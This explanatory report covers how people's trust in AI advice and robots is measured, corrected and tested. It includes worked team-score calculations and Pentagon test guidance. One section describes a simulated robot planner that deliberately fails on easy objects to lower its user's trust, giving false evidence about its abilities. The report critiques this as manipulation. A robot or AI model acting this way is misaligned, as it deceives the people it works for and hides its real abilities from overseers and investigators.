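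The task gave trust little chance to affect the results, however. Participants opened and checked 81% of the sets of suggestions, so most bad paths were easy to catch. The system also did not update a suggested path as the drone moved, and a drone might therefore have to turn back to follow even a good one. The number of drones and the size of the search area had a clearer effect. Participants found 91% of survivors with four drones in a small area and 83% with eight in a larger one. Hartzler and colleagues recommend a heavier workload in future experiments, so that people cannot check everything.

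### When an AI corrects a human adviser

People often get advice from someone who uses AI, and a system that catches that person's mistakes could in theory keep trust at the right level. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* reports a test with 157 people, who played students planning their courses with an adviser. Some advisers missed an invalid choice at first, and others made no error. The adviser worked alone, asked an AI to check the plan, or had an AI monitor the conversation automatically. Every participant ended up with a valid timetable.

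After advisers made an error, participants trusted them less and were less willing to use them again, even though someone always fixed the mistake. Catching the mistake did not increase trust in the AI. Neither version of the AI significantly reduced the damage to the adviser's reputation, though the drop in trust tended to be smallest with automatic monitoring. With about 26 people in each condition, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

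Trusting the adviser less was reasonable, since the error was real. Giving the AI no credit was less reasonable, unless participants saw a single catch as too little evidence. The AI was always right when it intervened, and participants followed a scripted exchange with no way of checking it. A clinic that shows patients its AI safety checks could therefore improve its results while patients lose confidence in its doctors. If those patients then stopped coming, the correction would have left them worse off.

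### What the remedies cost

Remedies that demand more thought take more time and annoy people. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, people who had to work out the number of beans from a hint spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they took on their first answer, as people given plain advice. Highlighting uncertain words lowered users' opinion of the model on every measure. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* reports that the forcing methods that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found most frustrating or cumbersome. Employees will probably switch off such a feature if they can, and may learn to click through it without thinking if they can't.

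Taking extra time and rejecting some good advice may be worthwhile when a wrong decision would do great harm, such as when a crew is deciding whether to fire on an aircraft. Both are harder to justify for routine decisions, especially when the machine is usually right and people already follow it too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. Making these radiologists more cautious about the predictions would have been a mistake.

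Agarwal's team concludes that, unless such errors can be corrected, it is usually best to give each case to either the radiologist or the AI, and rarely to both. This avoids having to correct anyone's trust case by case, but someone must still decide which cases go to whom. Ma's method for estimating whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right could help with that, if the estimates are accurate enough to act on without a person checking them.

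## Testing a system with the trust its users will really have

Attempts to correct misplaced trust have had modest and uneven effects. Testers can instead accept users' trust as it is and measure how well people and the machine perform together. A system then passes only if ordinary users do the job well enough with it, even if they trust it too much or too little.

### How to test a whole team

Testers start by deciding who the users will be, because trust varies widely between groups. Cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, were less than half as likely as the general public to trust a mistaken chatbot, according to Defense One (2026). They also looked more often at the chatbot's indications of confidence. A developer who tested a chatbot only on cadets would underestimate how often its errors mislead the general public.

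The task needs an equally clear definition. Razin and Alexander point out that a system with 93% accuracy can still be unsuitable if operators need it to do something else, or think it is doing something else.

Testers then measure the machine and the people separately, on the same cases and in the conditions of real use. The team has to beat both scores. Cases that both get wrong limit the team's score, which is why no team could score more than 95 in the 100 decisions. Unrealistic cases make all these figures misleading. According to Razin and Alexander, Patriot's testers used a few intercept tests against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths before the 2003 Iraq war. Many of the coalition sorties in the war had features missing from those tests.

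Next, testers record when people using the machine follow, check or override it, particularly when it fails. Realistic failures are hard to arrange because good machines seldom fail. If a machine is right 99% of the time, more than a third of users will see no failure in 100 decisions. Testers could make it fail more often, but people would then trust it less than they would at work, and the test would underestimate over-reliance. One compromise is to run the machine at its normal reliability until people's trust settles, then introduce a few typical failures. Razin and Alexander warn that trust takes time to build, so one short session is not enough.

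Researchers can use these records to fit a model of trust, estimating how much each success or failure changes a person's trust and how likely the person is to follow the machine at a given level of trust. The link from trust to action is the weaker part of the model, because people who report more trust use machines only slightly more. With enough records, researchers may do better to predict people's reliance directly from their earlier choices.

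A fitted model lets testers create simulated users, each with their own starting trust and reactions to success and failure, and run them through thousands of cases. Testers can then try out a worse sensor or a more sceptical workforce with little extra work. But the simulated users can behave only as the model allows. If everyone in the original test was well rested, the model contains no evidence about tired operators. Razin and Alexander add that a simulation needs to be realistic only in the ways that matter to the study. A crude picture of the terrain may be good enough for studying how people and an AI divide up decisions.

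Finally, testers report the team's result alongside the scores of the person alone and the machine alone, and show how much individual users differ from the average.

### The 100 decisions with three kinds of user

Suppose a user follows the machine on a share *r* of the 40 disagreements but cannot tell its good advice from its bad advice. On average, they get 25*r* answers right by following it and 15(1 − *r*) by keeping their own, on top of the 55 answers that both got right:

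expected score = 55 + 25*r* + 15(1 − *r*) = 70 + 10*r*

The table applies this to the three trust types. Their proportions come from Chung and Yang's 130 participants, but the share of advice each type follows is invented. Chung and Yang sorted people by how their trust changed, which does not determine how often they would follow a machine's advice in another task.

| Type of user | Proportion of users | Share of disagreements where they follow the machine | Expected score |
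|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Bayesian | 70% | 0.9 | 79 |
| Disbelieving | 19% | 0.2 | 72 |
| Oscillating | 11% | 0.5 | 75 |
| All users | 100% | 0.72 | 77.2 |

The average team would score about 77, which is better than a person alone (70) but worse than the machine alone (80). Ideal users, who follow the machine only when its confidence is high, would score 84. A developer who quoted the machine's own 80 would therefore overstate the average team's score by almost three points.

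Individual scores also vary widely around the average. If every user faced the same 100 decisions, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, partly because there are different types of user and partly because of luck. About one near-Bayesian user in five would, by luck, overrule the machine on the right cases and score more than 80. A tester with only a few participants might mistake one of them for an operator with unusually good judgement. With 20 participants drawn at random, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 1.6 points either side of the average, so a true average of 77 would be hard to distinguish from 76. Narrowing the interval to half a point either side would take about 200 participants.

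The verdict can also depend on the mix of users and on the machine's performance. The same reasoning gives a more general formula for a user who follows advice indiscriminately:

expected score = person's score + *r* × (machine's score − person's score)

Suppose the machine's accuracy falls to 60% in bad weather, while people still score 70 alone and follow the machine as often as before. The buyer requires the team to score at least 76 in normal conditions and 65 in bad weather.

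| Near-Bayesian, disbelieving and oscillating users | Average share followed | Normal conditions | Bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 19%, 11% | 0.72 | 77.2 (pass) | 62.8 (fail) |
| 90%, 10%, 0% | 0.83 | 78.3 (pass) | 61.7 (fail) |
| 30%, 60%, 10% | 0.44 | 74.4 (fail) | 65.6 (pass) |

Disbelievers lower the score in normal conditions and raise it in bad weather. No mix of these users can pass both tests, because the normal test requires an average share of at least 0.6 and the bad-weather test requires at most 0.5. Raising or lowering everyone's trust would not help. To pass both, users would have to notice when the machine had become less accurate and follow it less, or engineers would have to make it stop giving advice in bad weather.

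In normal conditions, whether the average team beats the machine working alone also depends on users' judgement. If some users followed the confidence labels perfectly and scored 84, while the others kept the original mix, about 41% of all users would have to follow the labels perfectly for the average team to reach the machine's score of 80.

### Robots that plan around trust

In these calculations the machine behaves the same way whoever is using it. Some researchers have instead designed machines that estimate their user's trust and choose their actions accordingly. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm that clears a table with a human partner. The table holds three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or step in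 and move the object themselves.

| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers first fitted a model to 222 people who did the task online with videos of the robot. Participants completed a four-question trust scale before the task and after each object. Success raised their trust and failure lowered it, and people with high trust lost the most after a failure. The model also predicts whether a person will step in:

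chance of leaving the robot alone = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *x* = *b* × points for success + (1 − *b*) × points for failure, where *b* is the person's belief that the robot will succeed. This belief rises with trust. When *b* is 0.5, the person lets the robot take the glass about 5% of the time and a bottle 62% of the time. For the glass, this rises to 50% when *b* is 0.75 and to 86% when *b* is 0.9.

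This model fitted people's choices slightly better than one that ignored trust (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4). This is only weak evidence that trust matters, because the trust model has two adjustable parameters for each object instead of one, and extra parameters usually improve the fit.

The robot's software cannot observe trust, so it keeps a probability for each trust level from 1 to 7 and updates these probabilities after every object. It then plans the sequence of actions with the highest expected total score. Engineers call this way of planning with hidden information a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A robot that ignores trust reaches for the glass first because it is worth the most. The trust-aware robot starts with the bottles, where people have little reason to step in, and leaves the glass until last.

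Chen and colleagues compared the two robots with 201 new people online and 20 in a laboratory with a real arm. Neither robot failed. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly higher in both experiments. Online, people stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. With the real arm, they never stepped in for the can and stepped in 71% less often for the glass. Average trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two robots, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the improvement.

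These results show that the order of actions affects reliance, but they are weaker evidence for the planning method. The comparison did not include a robot that always took the safest objects first, which might have done just as well. Because the robots never failed, it was always a mistake for a person to step in, so the experiments could show the benefit of raising trust but not of lowering it when it is too high.

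### When a robot should ask for help

A robot can also avoid an unwanted intervention by asking for help. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, studied a simulated robot that collects objects from grocery shelves. It succeeded 97% of the time when nothing blocked its path and 75% when there were obstacles. A supervisor watched through live video and could take control with a joystick. The team earned 3 points when the robot succeeded alone, 1 when it asked for help and none when the supervisor interrupted it, and it lost 4 when the robot failed.

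The researchers fitted their model to data from 33 students, each of whom supervised 71 attempts. In the model, trust is either high or low. When an object was hard to reach, the students let the robot try 94% of the time if their trust was high and 43% if it was low. They almost always let it try when the object was easy to reach, whatever their trust.

If the supervisor lets the robot try a hard object, the robot earns 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. Asking for help always earns 1 point. Trying is therefore better only if the chance that the supervisor will allow it is above 80% (1 ÷ 1.25). This requires the probability of high trust to be above about 0.73, the same threshold that the researchers' planning method produced. The robot should never ask for help with easy objects.

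Mangalindan and colleagues tested this rule on 18 other participants, who each worked, in random order, with a trust-aware robot that followed the rule and a robot that never asked for help. Teams had a median score of 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other. Trust scores on a version of Schaefer's questionnaire averaged 44 before the experiment, 50.7 after working with the trust-aware robot and 44.9 after working with the other.

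The baseline was weak, however. The researchers estimated that a robot would score almost the same by never asking for help with hard objects (1.02 points per object) as by always asking (1 point). A comparison with a robot that always asked would show how much the estimate of trust contributes, but the study did not test one.

In the model, when the robot asks for help with a hard object, a supervisor with low trust moves to high trust an estimated 13% of the time, perhaps because the robot seems cautious. The reported uncertainty is 17 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero. Supervisors were rarely in the low-trust state, so there was little data on how they leave it.

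### Whether steering trust is manipulation

Chen and colleagues also simulated a robot that would drop the wine glass 90% of the time. Letting it try would lose 7.8 points on average, so the person should step in. The researchers let the software fail on purpose and reduced the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3 points. The best plan was then for the robot to reach for the can first, to test the person's trust. If the person let the robot take the can, it deliberately failed with the bottles so that the person would trust it less and step in when it reached for the glass.

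Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a plan to make people trust the robot as much as possible. The result supports the view that developers should not simply maximise trust, but it comes entirely from the fitted model, because no participants worked with a robot that failed on purpose.

The objection is that this robot manipulates its user. Its deliberate failures give the person a more accurate view of how it will handle the glass, but they are false evidence about how it handles bottles. Chen and colleagues assume in their model that people do not expect the robot to deceive them, and the plan works only while that is true. A user who learned of the trick could no longer tell whether a failure was real, and neither could a safety investigator unless the robot's log recorded which failures were deliberate.

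Defenders can reply that every design influences trust, and that a machine which causes an accident by appearing too capable does more harm than one that drops a plastic bottle. The researchers' robot arm also could not speak, but that excuse applies only to machines with no other way to communicate. A light warning that the robot would probably drop an object would lower people's trust in it to handle the glass, without giving them a false belief about how well it handles the bottles.

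Some trust-aware behaviour avoids this objection. Starting with easy objects gives people true evidence in a helpful order, much as a new employee takes on simple jobs first. Asking for help is even more transparent, since the supervisor sees the request and can decide what it means. A useful test is whether a method would still work if users knew about it, and deliberate failure would not.

The risk is greater when the machine's owner and its user want different things. Chen and colleagues assume that the person and the robot share one score. A company could use the same mathematics to plan around customers' trust and increase its sales, changing only the table of points. Razin and Alexander report that technology companies already use research on trust to build persuasive products that hold people's attention. They add that vendors generally gain from maximising trust, and that signalling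 transparency can reassure users even when the system is not transparent.

Companies are also developing systems of this kind for the military. Aptima's *‘TRUST’M’ models human-machine trust to establish, maintain, and repair trust* announces a US Air Force-funded project that models a person's trust in a machine, assesses the machine's competence and adjusts its behaviour so that trust matches competence, rather than being as high as possible. Whether this method is honest depends on which adjustments the designers allow the machine to make. The table-clearing robot, for example, could fail on purpose only because the researchers had added that to its list of possible actions.

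Trust-aware machines are also harder to test. They behave differently with sceptics than with enthusiasts, so a test on one group shows little about how they will behave with the other.

### What the Pentagon tells its testers

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers military systems that act physically without continuous human control. It excludes decision aids that only give advice, so it would not apply to most of the AI systems in the advice experiments.

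The guidebook treats trustworthiness as something testers can measure more objectively than trust. A trustworthy system must above all perform well. It should also be safe, secure, reliable and understandable, report problems it cannot handle, and let people take control when it falls short. Testers should determine when the system works, when it does not, and when that is uncertain. The guidebook makes military leaders responsible for managing differences in people's experience and personality through education and training.

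Testing also depends on the operator's role. If a person must approve each action, testers examine whether the display lets that person make an informed decision. If a person only monitors the system, testers check whether it raises an alert when something is wrong and whether the person responds well. If nobody supervises it, they check that it stays within the commander's intent. One system can move between these roles during a mission, so the Department of Defense wants testers to examine the handovers and what happens when the system relies on a person to intervene and nobody does.

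Its discussion of missile defence explains why having a human in the chain is not enough. An operator may have too little time to respond, or may "blindly trust (or refuse to trust)" the system, so their approval adds no real judgement. Patriot's record supports this point and implies that testers should measure how operators affect the outcome, not just confirm that they are present.

The guidebook also recommends evaluating teams with more than questionnaires about users' opinions. It advises testers to measure how well people understand the situation, whether responsibilities are clear, how people and machines communicate, and how stress, workload and fatigue affect performance. Testers should relate these measurements to the result of the mission.

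This is close to the approach in the 100 decisions, but the advice is general. The section on team performance gives no formula for combining the measures and no acceptable level of over-reliance. The Department of Defense acknowledges that its models and measures of teaming are not yet comprehensive or mature. It also warns that the methods assume people respond predictably, which may not be true under stress. This is a serious limitation for simulated users, because testers would most like to replace real people with a model when testing for combat.

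### The Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation

The Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE), which the Pentagon set up in 2023, is meant to fill some of these gaps. It began as a pilot, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on ‘calibrated trust’ in AI*. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute leads it with the Pentagon's research office. In April 2024, Carnegie Mellon's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems* stated that there were no established standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI. The Center's task is to develop them, partly through experiments that mix live exercises with simulation and keep people involved.

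The best-documented field research on this kind of testing is the Army project that produced the questionnaire for soldiers. Mezzacappa and colleagues spent a month with troops, from before their training on new equipment until after their mock battles, giving out the questionnaire and recording what soldiers did. They put audio recorders on commanders and operators, clipped cameras to operators' uniforms and filmed the wider exercise. These recordings could show whether a soldier who reports trusting a drone also monitors it constantly.

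The researchers built their virtual environment from the terrain and scenarios of the tabletop war game, and added difficulties and errors from the war game and the mock battles. In the live drone test, they assigned soldiers to three groups whose drones had different levels of success. Soldiers therefore encountered realistic failures, and the researchers could compare their trust before and after the failures. In the mock battles, 11 members of one platoon rated their trust before training, after training, and after missions at two scales.

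In 2025 the researchers were still processing the recordings and relying on future funding to finish the analysis. So far the project has shown that researchers can collect such data during realistic exercises, but not that the data predict how soldiers will use a weapon.

### How far anyone has checked the models in the field

Researchers have tested trust models mainly on new people doing the same task, as Guo and Yang did with the Beta model. That model was less accurate when Bhat's team used it in a different simulated mission. Mangalindan and colleagues tested their rule on new students in the same simulated shop. Their model estimated trust only from supervisors' actions, and its estimates rose with the supervisors' own ratings. No one gave a rating below 3 on the scale from 0 to 10, so the researchers could not check the model on people with very little trust.

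The table-clearing study went further by fitting a model to the responses of people watching videos, then using it to control a real robot. The robot handled the same objects as in the videos, though, and only ten people used each version of it. Chen and colleagues also treat trust as a single number and assume that the robot's abilities never change. Both assumptions would be risky for a system that does several jobs and receives software updates.

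None of these teams compared a model's predictions with records of people using a machine at work, though such a check could be fairly simple. Before release, testers would write down the share of advice they expect users to follow and the share of errors they expect users to catch, with a range for each. They would then compare these predictions with logs from the first months of use, separately for experienced and new users. If the real figures fell outside the ranges, the testers would have to revise the model before using it to approve the next version.

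Such logs would be more useful for checking predicted reliance than predicted scores. Researchers know the right answer to every case in the laboratory, but in the field it may emerge late or never. A bank finds out whether a borrower defaults, but not whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid. The people who trust a system least may also stop using it, so the log would overstate the workforce's trust.
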